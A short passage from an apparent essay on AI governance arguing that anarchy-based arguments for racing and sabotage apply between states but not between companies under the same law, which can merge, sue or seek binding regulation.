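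Theories about war and sabotage apply only to states. A government might attack a rival's data centre and face nothing worse than retaliation, but an executive who ordered such an attack would risk prison. Even accidental break-ins have legal consequences for companies. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) reports that the Federal Trade Commission opened an investigation into several AI developers after a series of such break-ins in 2026. The lack of an enforcer also lasts only between states, or between companies that answer to different governments.

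Companies in the same country can merge, sue each other or ask for a law that binds them all, so the claim that anarchy forces competitors to rely on themselves does not apply to them. An American company can reasonably say it fears Chinese competitors that American law cannot restrain. It has a much weaker excuse for racing other American companies if it lobbies against a law that would slow them all down.
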